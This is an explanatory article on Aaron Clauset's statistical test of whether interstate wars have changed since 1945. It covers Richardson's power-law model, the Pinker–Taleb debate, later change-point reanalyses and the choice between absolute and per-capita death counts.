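# Clauset's test of the long peace: has the size of wars changed since 1945?

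## The statistics of war and the dispute over the long peace, 1944 to 2016

The long peace is the period since 1945, in which wars between states have continued but very large ones have been few and no world war has broken out. Scholars disagree about whether war has changed or the lull is a quiet stretch produced by a random process with fixed rules. In 2018 Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, tested the second possibility on 95 interstate wars. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, restated his finding that a process with fixed rules produces lulls like this one more often than not, and that the present lull would have to last roughly another century to count as a statistically significant trend.

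### Richardson's two claims

Clauset tested a process described by Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a British meteorologist and pacifist. In papers of 1944 and 1948, Richardson drew mainly on wars between 1820 and 1945 to make claims about when wars begin and how large they grow.

Richardson held that wars begin according to a Poisson process, in which every year carries the same chance of a new war, regardless of what happened in earlier years. Such a process produces both clusters and quiet spells by chance. Michael Spagat's talk *Pinker versus Taleb* (2017) gives the example of huge wars that come once every 80 years on average. The world could then easily go 150 years without one, since the chance of a gap that long is e^(−150/80), or about 15%.

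In most of this literature, the size, or severity, of a war means its battle deaths, which exclude most civilian deaths and most deaths from famine and disease. Richardson held that war sizes follow a power law. Above some minimum, the probability density of a war of size x is proportional to x^(−α), where the exponent α is called the scaling parameter. The probability that a war exceeds size x falls more slowly, as x^(−(α−1)), and a smaller α makes very large wars more common. If α is 1.5, close to Clauset's estimate of 1.53, about one in three of the wars that reach any given size also reach ten times that size, and one in ten reach a hundred times. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve.

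Together the two claims make a stationary model, one whose rules stay the same over time even if its results vary widely. A new war is as likely to start in a given year in the 1820s as in one in the 1940s, and the size of any new war comes from the same distribution. If the world works like this, an apparent trend in war is due to chance.

### Why averages drift

A long peace that arises by chance can last for decades, because a power law with a small enough α has no finite average for war sizes to return to. The average size of a war is the integral of x times its density, so it depends on the integral of x^(1−α). If that integral is cut off at a largest size M, the result contains a term in M^(2−α). For α above 2, the term shrinks to zero as M grows, and the average settles at a finite value. For α below 2, the term and the average grow without limit. With α = 1.5, the average rises as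 the square root of M.

Any finite list of wars still has an average, but the average does not settle as the list grows. The largest of n wars is typically near the size that one war in n exceeds, which grows as n^(1/(α−1)), or n² for α = 1.5. Doubling the number of wars then roughly quadruples the largest and, because the largest war dominates the total, roughly doubles the average. The average jumps when a war sets a new record for size, then tends to fall until the next record.

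Clauset illustrates the pattern with heights. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the real average of about 1.7 metres, some 180 million people would be only 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as an adult male giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who met these people in random order would see long runs of tiny people, then a giant who changed the average height seen so far. If anything, the example understates the pattern, because it assumes that heights have a finite average.

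The same property can hide a serious danger. Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, used a list of 362 wars, including civil wars, from the early nineteenth century to 1945. Two of them, the world wars, were at least as large as the First World War, which suggests a chance of about 0.006 that any new war will grow to that size. At that rate, the world has roughly a 30% chance of getting through 200 wars without another that large. If the true chance were one in 10,000, it would have about a 98% chance. A record of 200 smaller wars is therefore only about three times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one.

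### Pinker's claim

The historian John Lewis Gaddis coined the phrase "long peace" in a 1986 article on the stability of the postwar international system, to describe the absence of war between great powers. The psychologist Steven Pinker used the phrase in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), where he argued more broadly that violence of nearly every kind, from war and slavery to the spanking of children, had declined over long stretches of history, and that people today "may be living in the most peaceable era" of the species. He warned in the preface that the decline had not been smooth and might not continue.

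Pinker's claim about war was narrower than many readers supposed. As he restated it in *Fooled by Belligerence*, wars among great powers and among developed states grew steadily more destructive from 1500 to 1945, then fell almost to zero. He presented this as a fact about the past that needs explaining, and denied having forecast that major wars could not return. He did not dispute Richardson either. His book has a dozen pages on the heavy tail of war sizes and more on the randomness of their timing, and a University of Oslo page quotes his remark about Richardson that "the obscure physicist was right". He also accepted that a power law of this sort has no calculable mean, so he did not claim that the mean had fallen.

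Pinker considered whether the long peace was a lucky streak and thought it unlikely, mostly because of evidence other than counts of wars. Conscription, length of military service and military spending as a share of GDP had all dropped. Conquest of territory had nearly vanished as an aim or outcome of war, and developed states had stopped planning wars against each other. Scholars had noted several of these changes more than three decades earlier, before the peace was long enough to look impressive. This partly addresses the concern that people noticed the streak only because it had lasted.

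### Taleb's objection

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, replied in a note titled "The 'Long Peace' is a Statistical Illusion". The online magazine This View of Life (2012) drew attention to the note and to Pinker's answer. Taleb later set out the objection more fully with Pasquale Cirillo, a statistician at Delft. In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, they accused Pinker of explaining why violence had dropped before establishing that it had. They cited a precedent from 1858, at the start of the most murderous century in history. The historian Henry Thomas Buckle had looked back on nearly forty years of European peace, only recently interrupted, and asked how much of the improvement was due to moral feelings.

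The serious statistical point behind the ridicule was that, when the sizes of wars have a heavy tail, a claim that violence has fallen needs far more data than a claim that it has risen. One enormous war is enough to prove that such wars happen, but a long period without one proves very little.

The two sides also disagreed about what would count as a decline in war. Pinker held that the chance of war could fall while the damage from the worst imaginable war rose, and that whether the world had then become safer was a matter of semantics. Cirillo and Taleb found this incoherent, since extreme events almost entirely determine the mean of a heavy-tailed variable, so anyone unsure of the tail is unsure of the mean. They are right about expected deaths, but the chance that France and Germany will fight in a given decade is a frequency, and it can fall a long way whatever happens to expected deaths.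 Much of the dispute came from switching between frequency and expected deaths, and from the phrase "long peace", which Cirillo and Taleb broadened to cover any decline in war.

### Two thousand years of conflicts

Cirillo and Taleb (2015) made the technical case in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. They assembled 565 conflicts with more than 3,000 deaths each, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in 60 AD to the war against the Islamic State. The list includes civil wars and a few murderous dictatorships, and counts civilian deaths as well as soldiers'. Historical figures are unreliable (estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million dead to 36 million), so Cirillo and Taleb re-ran the analysis with figures drawn at random between the lowest and highest estimates, and again with some conflicts missing, and found that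 the shape of the distribution's tail hardly changed.

Their estimate corresponds to an α of about 1.67 for the raw death counts and about 1.63 for counts rescaled to the world population of 2015. Both values are below 2, which implies an infinite mean, but the true mean must be finite because no war can kill more people than exist.

Their solution was what they called a dual distribution. Let L be the smallest conflict considered and H the largest possible, 7.2 billion deaths. They replaced each size Y with

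φ(Y) = L − H · log((H − Y) / (H − L)).

The formula barely changes small values of Y, so a war with 73 million dead stays at about 73 million. As Y approaches H, the transformed value grows toward infinity. A war that killed half of humanity becomes about 5 billion, and one that killed 99% becomes about 33 billion. Because the transformed sizes have no upper limit, the standard mathematics of extreme values applies to them. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a heavy-tailed curve to these sizes, converted it back to real deaths and calculated the mean.

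For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, in rescaled figures, this "shadow mean" came to 36.9 million, against 17.7 million for the plain average of the recorded conflicts. With other thresholds, the shadow mean was 1.85 to 2.88 times the plain average. It is higher because the worst conflict on the list killed 19% of the world's population, while the fitted curve allows for wars that kill far more. The correction therefore extrapolates beyond the deadliest recorded conflict. If the curve holds in that range, the historical average badly understates the danger of war, whether or not that danger changed in 1945.

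To look for change over time, Cirillo and Taleb measured the gaps between conflicts. Wars with at least 5 million dead were 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied so much that six or seven decades without such a war were little evidence of change. With rescaled deaths, the average gap falls to 35 years, which makes this argument much weaker. They also tested the timing of large conflicts since 1500, for which records are better, and could not reject a Poisson process with a constant rate.

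The conclusions they drew from this vary in strength. In the technical paper they wrote that the data were "not in favor (nor against)" a structural change, and the tests support only this cautious conclusion. *The Decline of Violent Conflicts* repeats it, but its summary goes further and states that there is no scientific basis for talk of a change in risk.

### A break in 1945

Spagat, an economist at Royal Holloway, University of London, became the most persistent critic of this step. In an essay for Sense About Science USA, *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015), Spagat objected that Cirillo and Taleb had assumed a single war-making process from Roman infantry formations to nuclear weapons, and then allowed only the slow accumulation of war counts to overturn that assumption. If the average gap between wars of 10 million deaths or more had lengthened from 100 years to 500 in 1945, seventy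 years without such a war would have a probability of 50% under the old rate and 87% under the new one. That would be only weak evidence of the change. The probability under the old rate would fall to 5% only after 300 years without such a war.

The argument moved to *Significance*, the magazine of the Royal Statistical Society. Spagat told a reader in *Ask a statistician* that another really huge war was possible but extremely unlikely, and Cirillo and Taleb (2016) responded in *What are the chances of war?*. Spagat and Pinker, in *Warfare*, a letter of June 2016, compared the problem to drawing numbered balls from an urn. They said the question was whether someone had tampered with the urn, and that nobody was claiming a run of low numbers proved it held no high ones. To detect tampering, they argued, it helps to watch the urn as well as the balls, which for war means looking at alliances,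 armies, norms and institutions. Cirillo and Taleb replied that central banks and other financial institutions had also given people reasons to believe in stability, and that financial crises had since been at least as severe as before.

Cirillo and Taleb declined to share their list of conflicts, so other researchers could not check their work. Spagat and van Weezel reported in 2018 that the list was still unavailable. Cirillo and Taleb's robustness checks make it less likely that a few bad figures drove the result, but outsiders could not use the list to study a different question.

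A good fit to the whole two thousand years of data does not show whether the wars after 1945 differed from those before, which was the question that mattered. Spagat and van Weezel illustrated this with 565 coin flips, one for each conflict. The coin is fair for the first 500 flips and lands heads only 30% of the time for the last 65. The expected total is about 270 heads, against 282 or 283 for a fair coin, and chance alone could easily produce that shortfall. A test of all 565 flips together would therefore probably find nothing wrong. But the last 65 would contain about 20 heads instead of the expected 32 or 33, and a fair coin gives so few only about once in 500 tries. War sizes are much harder to test than coins because the wars that matter most are very rare, so even a direct test at 1945 might miss a real change.

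Taleb made one attempt to examine the postwar years separately, in *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*. He started from a spike the size of the Second World War, simulated about 206 later conflicts from the model fitted to all two thousand years, and drew a straight line through the results, repeating this 100,000 times. The actual decline since 1945 was well within the scatter of the simulated slopes. But the scatter was so wide that the method had almost no statistical power, the chance that a test detects a change of a given size if the change is real. If all 206 later conflicts had killed nobody, the line would have fallen by about 32,000 deaths per conflict, less than a tenth of the standard deviation of the simulated slopes. Since the test could not reliably detect even a complete end to war deaths, its result is not evidence against a smaller reduction.

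By 2016, both sides in the exchange between Pinker and Taleb accepted Richardson's heavy tail and the possibility of another huge war, but neither had shown how surprising the postwar record would be if nothing had changed. Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, had made a simple calculation of this kind, and had argued in 2013 that the lull looked more like a statistical anomaly than a historical fact, as Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?* reported. The exchange still lacked a test on public data that took 1945 as the dividing line, simulated many alternative histories under fixed rules, and counted how many contained a peace as long and as quiet as the real one.

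## Clauset's 2018 test

Clauset ran such a test in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). He used the Correlates of War project, a public dataset of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. It lists 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. The largest is the Second World War, with 16,634,907 recorded battle deaths. Nearly four in five of the wars ended within two years of starting, so dating each war to the year it began makes little difference.

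### Sizes and onset years

Clauset first checked whether Richardson's two claims describe these wars. A power law with α = 1.53 ± 0.07 fitted the 51 wars with 7,061 or more battle deaths. He then generated artificial sets of wars from the fitted curve, and 78% of them differed from it at least as much as the real wars do. The real wars therefore look like an ordinary sample from a power law. Below 7,061 deaths the distribution is slightly more curved, and different processes may produce these smaller wars.

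A new war began every 1.91 years on average, though one gap lasted 18 years. When Clauset ran the same check on the gaps, 13% of the artificial sets differed from the constant-rate model at least as much as the real set did. The fit is weaker here, but a constant rate is still plausible.

As with Spagat and van Weezel's coin flips, a good fit to the whole period does not rule out a change partway through, so Clauset also looked at the order of the large wars.

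### Replaying history

Clauset's simplest model keeps the real onset years of all 95 wars and gives each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes. Each size goes back into the pool after it is drawn, a procedure called a bootstrap, so a simulated history may contain two wars the size of the Second World War. About 37% of histories contain none. The model has no trend in war sizes because every war draws from the same pool, and it does not depend on the power law because the sizes come from the record.

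Clauset also ran two other stationary models, in which the number of large wars varies more from one simulated history to the next, and reached similar conclusions.

Clauset defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years on average. The Second World War is counted in this period because it began in 1939. Only five began from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years: the wars in Korea and Vietnam, the Iran–Iraq War, the Gulf War and the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea. Clauset got similar results with other high thresholds.

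Ten of the nineteen earlier wars began in 1914–1939, a period Clauset calls the "great violence". The other nine began in the 91 years before 1914, or about one a decade, which is not far from the postwar pace. The long peace looks unusual mainly when compared with the decades just before it. Clauset wrote that the long peace "has simply balanced the books", a phrase quoted in University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018).

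The simulations support this reading. About 10.7% of the simulated histories contained a stretch as violent as 1914–1939, with ten or more large wars in 27 years. About 62.2% contained a stretch at least as quiet as the long peace, with five or fewer large wars over 64 years.

### How surprising was 1940–2003?

The 62.2% is the chance that a simulated history contains at least one quiet stretch, which could fall in any of the 118 overlapping 64-year windows in 181 years. This is the right figure for deciding whether such lulls are rare in general, but it does not give the chance that the specific years 1940 to 2003 would be so quiet.

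That chance is much lower. The calculations that follow are simple checks and are not Clauset's own. About 39 of the 95 wars began in 1940–2003. If each had a one-in-four chance of growing large, almost ten of them should have done so. The binomial probability of five or fewer is

Σ C(39, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(39−k), summed from k = 0 to 5, or about 0.05.

The probability of so few large wars depends on what the calculation holds fixed. Wars overall began more often after 1940 than before, so taking the 39 onsets as given makes the shortage of large wars more striking. If the number of onsets is also left to chance, the long-run rate of 24 large wars in 181 years implies an average of 8.5 in a 64-year period, and the probability of five or fewer rises to about 15%. Comparing the two periods directly gives a lower probability. About 34% of the wars before 1940 were large (19 of 56), against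 13% afterwards (5 of 39). If the 95 sizes were shuffled at random among the wars, the later period would get five or fewer large ones only about 2% of the time.

All three figures overstate the evidence for a change, because people chose this window after seeing that it was quiet. The window also starts right after the most violent years in the record, so a return to normal would look like an improvement. But someone who knew nothing of the later wars might still have picked 1945 as a likely turning point, because it brought nuclear weapons and the United Nations. It is reasonable to give more weight to the fixed-window figures if that argument is persuasive, or to stay closer to 62% if the date seems to have been picked to fit the lull.

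### How long the peace would have to last

Clauset also extended the simulations into the future. In each simulated year after 2003, a new war began with a fixed probability, set to match the historical average of one every 1.91 years. He extended the real record by assuming that large wars would continue at the postwar pace of one every 12.8 years. He then looked for the date by which 95% of the simulated histories had more large wars than the extended record.

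In the simplest model, the long peace would become statistically significant about 100 years after 2003, when the data end. The paper's full range is 100 to 140 years, which puts the date between about 2103 and 2143. The other two models probably account for the upper end, since a pattern takes longer to stand out when the simulations vary more. Clauset adds that even if no large war had occurred anywhere after 2003, the date would have come only a few decades earlier.

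The 100 to 140 years are the time needed for the whole record since 1823 to look unusually peaceful, because Clauset's curves count large wars from that year. This is a more demanding standard than showing that the postwar years differ from earlier ones, so the wait can be long even though the fixed-window probability is already near 0.05. By 2003 the actual total of large wars was 24, which is also the average total in the simplest model, because that model draws on the same 95 sizes. The great violence and the long peace had offset each other, so the projection starts with no shortfall. If the count had begun in 1940, the projection would have started with the postwar shortfall.

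The projection also uses only the dates and sizes of wars. Clauset told Nautilus that a model that included where wars took place, who fought in them and why might shorten the wait somewhat.

### Large wars since 2003

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 started a war with a death toll far above Clauset's threshold. The news outlets Meduza and Mediazona analysed a database that hackers took from Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency. Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026) gives their estimate of at least 490,000 registered Russian military deaths by the end of September 2026. That is about 18 times the threshold, without counting Ukrainian deaths. The estimate exceeds 700,000 when it includes missing soldiers, many of whom are probably dead.

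Ukraine's losses are less certain. In February 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky put the country's dead at 55,000 or more, with many others missing (Cole 2026, *Russia Suffers Record Troop Losses in One Day*). The think tank CSIS estimated 500,000 to 600,000 Ukrainian casualties, including the wounded, up to December 2025.

The war in Ukraine appears to be the only interstate war since 2003 to pass the threshold. The civil wars in Syria and in Ethiopia's Tigray region were probably large enough, but Clauset's test excludes civil wars. One large war in 23 years is compatible with either view of the long peace. At the postwar pace, 1.8 would be expected in that time. At the long-run rate, about three would be expected, but there would still be one or none roughly 19% of the time.

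If Ukraine is the only addition, six large wars began in the 87 years from 1940 to 2026. At the long-run rate, the expected number is between 11 and 12, and the chance of six or fewer is about 6%, down from 15% for the period ending in 2003. So the war in Ukraine did not end the long peace in Clauset's sense, and the case for a change is slightly stronger than when his data ended, though the warning about choosing the period after the fact still applies.

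### The chance of another war as large as the Second World War

If the pattern of wars has not changed since 1945, a world war is as likely now as it was before. On that assumption, Clauset put the chance of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War at 0.43 ± 0.01 over 100 years.

A simple calculation comes close to this figure. The record has one such war in 181 years, so the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − e^(−100/181), or about 0.42.

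The fitted power law gives a slightly lower estimate. About 54% of wars (51 of 95) reach 7,061 deaths, and the chance that one of these reaches 16,634,907 is (16,634,907 / 7,061)^(−0.53), or about 1.6%. Multiplying these percentages gives a 0.9% chance that any new war is that large. At one war every 1.91 years, about 52 wars start in a century, and the chance that at least one of them is that large is 37%.

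The two results are less precise than their close agreement suggests. The first calculation uses a single event. In the second, changing α by its margin of 0.07 in either direction gives answers from about 0.23 to 0.55. The published margin of 0.01 is far narrower and probably reflects only the limited number of simulations. All of these numbers also depend on the assumption that the risk did not change after 1945, so they are not evidence that it stayed the same.

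### Why absolute deaths, and why only wars between states

Pinker and others often divide war deaths by world population. Clauset used absolute numbers, partly because Richardson had defined his model that way. He also thinks dividing by population makes sense as a model of war only if every person on Earth contributes equally and independently to violence, which he doubts. In his example, doubling Canada's population would then raise the level of violence in a war in Yemen. He finds little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. Population has risen so much in 200 years that dividing by it nearly always creates an apparent decline, even if war itself has not changed.

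He makes a similar objection to counting wars per pair of states. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of states, and the number of states has risen almost tenfold in two centuries. Even if the number of wars had stayed constant, the number per pair would have fallen by nearly 99%.

Clauset accepts that population has some effect on the size of wars and that per-capita figures have other uses. For example, they measure the danger to an individual. If wars have stayed the same absolute size while the world's population has multiplied, the average person's chance of dying in battle has fallen, which is a real improvement even if the process that generates wars is the same. His argument is therefore strongest against treating a per-capita decline as proof that this process has changed. The results of later reanalyses depended heavily on the choice of measure.

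Clauset excluded civil wars because they have different causes and tend to be smaller, with relatively few very large ones. Including them would have given him a much bigger sample, since they were about three times as numerous as interstate wars over the same period. But a shift from interstate to civil wars could then have looked like a decline in the size of wars, even if neither kind had become smaller.

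### How large a change could the test miss?

Clauset acknowledges that any test has limited statistical power with only 95 wars, few of them large. He thinks this is partly why the projection runs for a century. The fixed-window calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose that the chance of a new war growing large had halved in 1940, from one in four to one in eight. Thirty-nine wars would still produce six or more large ones about 36% of the time, and in those cases the result would not look significant. A test that accepts a quiet stretch anywhere in the record is even less sensitive.

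Clauset nonetheless argues that the stationary model fits well enough to limit how much the risk of large wars can have changed since 1945, and that any change "cannot have been a dramatic shift".

There is such a limit, but it is loose. Five large wars in 64 years is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere between one every 5.5 years and one every 39 years. The rate before 1940 was one every 6.2 years. The postwar record is therefore compatible with no fall at all, but also with a fall to about a sixth of the earlier rate, which many people would call dramatic.

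The limit also applies to all wars above 26,625 deaths, many of them far smaller than a world war. No war since 1945 has been on the scale of the world wars, so the record sets no limit on how far the probability of such a war may have fallen. Pinker's claim was about wars among great powers and developed states, and a large drop in the risk of those wars could leave Clauset's count of large wars almost unchanged.

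Clauset told his university that, statistically speaking, "the efforts to create peace have not changed the frequency of war". The test supports the more careful statement in his later chapter, that these efforts have not yet changed the statistics enough to tell whether they are working.

### Stability in a changing world

Clauset calls the stability in the number and size of interstate wars a profound mystery, because population, trade, technology, the number of states and the ways people fight have all changed enormously since 1823. He offers several possible explanations for it.

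The global total may hide changes within regions that cancelled each other out. European powers settled into peace after 1945, while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. This balance could be a coincidence, in which case it may not last. Alternatively, the forces behind Europe's wars and its later peace may have helped cause the wars elsewhere.

Many measures of violence have fallen, but terrorist attacks and military disputes short of war seem to have become more frequent. Clauset also suggests that forces for peace can produce a backlash. For example, economic ties between countries may discourage war at first but later feed a nationalism that makes war more likely.

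In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2026) analysed yearly death counts for civil and interstate wars since 1946. They found that large wars become large through escalation, as the fighting grows more intense over time. A simple model of escalation reproduced the full range of war sizes, while models without escalation did not produce large enough wars. If wars have always escalated in much the same way, the distribution of their sizes could stay stable even as weapons and states change. However, the data do not cover earlier wars, so they cannot show whether wars escalated differently before the long peace.

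There may also be less to explain than Clauset supposes. His test would often miss a halving of the risk, so the risk could have changed even though the data are consistent with a stationary model.

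## Reanalyses that looked for a change, 2018 to 2020

In the two years after Clauset published his test, several researchers reanalyzed war records to look for a change the test might have missed. Some chose a date in advance, usually 1945 or 1950, and compared the wars before and after it. Others used change-point analysis, which treats the date of a possible change as unknown.

In a change-point analysis, the researcher splits the wars at each possible date in turn, fits one distribution to the earlier wars and another to the later ones, and measures how much better the two distributions fit the data than a single one. The date with the largest improvement is the estimated change point. Estimating the date from the data answers the complaint that people picked 1945 because they had already noticed the lull that followed.

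Testing many possible dates also raises the risk of a false alarm, because some split in any random series will look impressive by luck. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level, run on data with no change, would have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. The problem is milder here because splits at neighbouring dates share most of their wars, but the best of many splits still needs stronger evidence than a date fixed beforehand.

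### A break in 1965

The statistician Nils Lid Hjort, who had sat on a panel with Clauset in Oslo in January 2018, described such a search in a University of Oslo blog post. He used Clauset's 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. If the sizes of these wars follow a power law with exponent α, then dividing each size by 7,061 and taking the natural logarithm gives values that follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/(α−1). Hjort could therefore look for a change in α by looking for a change in this average, which is finite even when the average size of a war is infinite.

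The clearest split fell on 7 February 1965, the start of the second phase of the Vietnam War in the Correlates of War data. The average logarithm was 2.219 for the 37 wars before that date and 1.077 for the 14 after it. These averages correspond to α values of 1.45 and 1.93, so very large wars had become rarer relative to smaller ones. Hjort gave a p-value of 0.007 for the difference.

That figure is too low, mainly because it was calculated as if 1965 had been chosen before anyone looked at the data. The calculation also seems to contain a mistake. The averages and group sizes that Hjort reports give a one-sided p-value of about 0.018, and the result is 0.007 only if the two groups' degrees of freedom are swapped.

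Hjort also ran two overall checks that do not fix the date of a change at 1965 in advance. He kept a running total of how far the wars departed from the no-change model. This total should fluctuate around zero if nothing changed and peak at a real break. It peaked at the Vietnam War, but not high enough to reject the no-change hypothesis. His averages imply a p-value of roughly 0.46 for this check. A version weighted to detect change points gave 0.06. These p-values are better guides to the evidence than 0.007, and they suggest that a change in the largest wars is possible but far from established. Hjort thought it plausible that the pattern had changed, but warned that the range of possible dates was very wide.

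### From the largest wars to all of them

The 51 largest wars make up just over half of the 95 in Clauset's data. When Hjort fitted curves to all 95, the median size was 11,808 deaths for wars that began before 1945 and 5,330 for those that began later. Separate curves for the two periods did better on a standard criterion for choosing between models, though he conceded that the difference was not drastically significant.

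In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) turned this into a full change-point analysis. They modelled the sizes of all 95 wars with the inverse Burr distribution, a curve from actuarial science that approximates a power law for the largest wars but also fits the smaller ones. The most likely change point was now 1950.

The date of the break remained uncertain. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that it could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. Nygård said that wars after the Korean War had killed a quarter as many people as wars before it. If he was comparing averages, the two world wars account for much of that gap. Cunen thought the evidence was already good enough to call the world more peaceful, while Clauset wanted to wait another century or more.

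Analysis of the largest wars alone suggested a change in 1965, while analysis of the full list suggested 1950. Including every war gives a test more data, but it also lets small wars strongly influence the result. The typical war could become smaller without a world war becoming less likely. A curve fitted to wars of all sizes links the typical size to the chance of a world war, but this helps only if the curve has the right shape at the largest sizes, where there are hardly any wars.

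### Several breaks at once

A group at the University of York dropped the fixed curve altogether. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, looked for any number of breaks by minimising

C(segment 1) + C(segment 2) + … + C(segment m+1) + f(m).

Here m is the number of change points, C measures how badly a single distribution describes the wars in one segment, and f is a penalty that grows with m. Without the penalty, the best solution would have far too many change points. Fagan and colleagues calculated C from the observed distribution of war sizes, with extra weight on the largest wars, so they did not have to assume a power law.

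They used artificial series of 600 wars to test two ways of setting the penalty. When the series contained no change, one method produced three or more change points about 64% of the time, and the other produced at least one about 45% of the time. They therefore relied on dates on which both methods agreed. In series with one real change, only about a third of the change points from the better method were within eight wars, or roughly three years, of the true date.

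Fagan and colleagues found breaks in 1913 and 1946 in the full Correlates of War data, which include civil, colonial and non-state wars. They repeated the analysis on political scientist Kristian Gleditsch's expanded version of the data and found possible breaks before the First World War, in the mid-1930s, after the Second World War and in 1994, but the two methods did not agree on any of them. When they divided deaths by world population, both methods supported a break in 1994.

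In the 2019 preprint *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues summarised the changes as falling around 1910, 1950, the 1830s and 1994. In the published summary they gave only broad periods: the early to mid-nineteenth century, the early to mid-twentieth, and the late twentieth. The broader wording suits the method's limited precision. They also added simulations in which dividing by population could move, hide or create a change point.

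The breaks in 1913 and 1946 mark the start and end of an exceptionally violent period. They support the idea that something changed after the Second World War, but they do not show that wars since then have been smaller than those of the nineteenth century. Clauset's simulations showed that a period this violent can also arise by chance.

### Deaths as a share of world population

Spagat and van Weezel chose the date of the possible change in advance. They changed the measure to per-capita severity, which is a war's battle deaths divided by the world's population when the war began. They also added civil wars and used Gleditsch's data, which gave them 574 wars from 1816 to 2007.

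For any given size, they assumed that each later war had the same chance of reaching it as the share of earlier wars that had, and calculated the probability that so few later wars would reach it. The Second World War killed 781 people per 100,000, the highest rate of the 362 wars up to 1945. If each of the 212 later wars had a 1 in 362 chance of reaching that level, the probability that none would is (361/362)^212, or 0.56. For wars at least as large as the First World War (499 per 100,000), the probability is (360/362)^212, or 0.31. For wars at least as large as the American Civil War (52 per 100,000), it is 0.17.

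At a slightly smaller size, the p-value rises back to 0.47, because the last phase of the Chinese Civil War began after 1945 and killed 51 people per 100,000. With the break at 1945, Spagat and van Weezel could not reject the no-change hypothesis at the 5% level for any size.

With the break at 1950, they could reject the hypothesis of no change for many sizes, in some cases at the 1% level. The later date moves the Chinese Civil War and the Korean War into the earlier period, which then contains the eight largest wars per capita. The p-value still rises to about 0.5 at the sizes of the wars in Vietnam, southern Sudan, and Iran and Iraq. The p-values are not adjusted for the many combinations of size and date tested.

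Spagat and van Weezel said they had not refuted Clauset, since per-capita sizes could have changed while absolute sizes had not. They called this combination an interesting puzzle.

In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, van Weezel (2020) used 570 wars from Gleditsch's data to estimate the probability of a decline. For each possible break year from 1859 to 1970, van Weezel took the share of earlier wars above a given size, updated it with the later wars, and calculated the probability that the updated share was lower. A result near 0.5 would suggest no change.

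For absolute deaths, the probability of a decline, averaged across the nine minimum sizes, never rose above 0.37. This average is slightly too low because one minimum size was 1,000 deaths, which every war in the data reaches, so the share of wars that large could not fall. Leaving it out raises the peak only to about 0.42. For per-capita deaths, the probability was highest with a break in 1947 and stayed above 0.66 for every break year from 1940 onwards. Van Weezel used 0.66 as the threshold for calling a decline likely, following guidance written for the UN's climate panel.

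### Braumoeller's case against a decline

Braumoeller came to the opposite conclusion in his book *Only the Dead* (2019). He compared wars up to and including the Second World War with later ones on several measures, including total battle deaths, deaths relative to world population, and deaths relative to the combined population of the countries at war. He preferred the last measure, which counts people as at risk only once their own country is fighting.

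Braumoeller used a test designed to cope with extreme values instead of comparing averages. He found no good evidence that wars had become less deadly, even relative to population. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports his view that any apparent decline in deadliness was within the normal range of variation. He did find that countries started fewer conflicts after the Cold War.

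Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, expected scholars to treat Braumoeller's book as the definitive assessment of whether interstate war had declined, but he was mainly discussing how often wars begin. A book note from the Peace Research Institute Oslo called Braumoeller's case on the size of wars "weak and confused". Braumoeller had fitted power laws to the wars before and after the Second World War and failed to reject the hypothesis that their slopes were equal. With so few large wars, he could easily have got that result even if the slopes were quite different.

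*Is War Less Deadly?*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses a simpler method and gets a different result on some of the same measures. It plots the logarithm of deaths over time for conflicts from 1816 to 2014, using a newer dataset. The trend is flat for total deaths but slopes down for deaths relative to world population, to the population of the countries at war, and to the size of their armed forces. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of the world wars, so these trends mostly describe ordinary wars.

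### Why the results differ

The choice between absolute and per-capita deaths matters most. When Spagat and van Weezel varied their choices one at a time, not dividing deaths by population gave a very different result from their main one.

Population growth alone could explain most of the per-capita decline. World population rose from 1.65 billion in 1900 to 6.07 billion in 2000, so a war had to kill 3.7 times as many people to reach the same per-capita size. With Clauset's α of 1.53, the share of wars reaching any given per-capita size would fall by a factor of 3.7^0.53, or about two, even if absolute sizes had not changed. Van Weezel found a similar drop. For most per-capita sizes, the share of wars that reached them after 1946 was around half of what the earlier record predicted.

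Absolute battle deaths are not a neutral measure either. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that because of better medicine, many soldiers who would once have died are now only wounded. In modern armies the number of wounded for each soldier killed has risen from about three to about ten. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel reply in a later paper, *After the Hemoclysm*, that saving these lives is part of the decline in deaths. That is reasonable if the question is how many people wars kill, but it does not show that states have become less willing to fight. Spagat and his colleagues add that battle deaths leave out disease, which killed more American soldiers than the enemy did in every US war before the Second World War. Counting all deaths might therefore show a larger decline.

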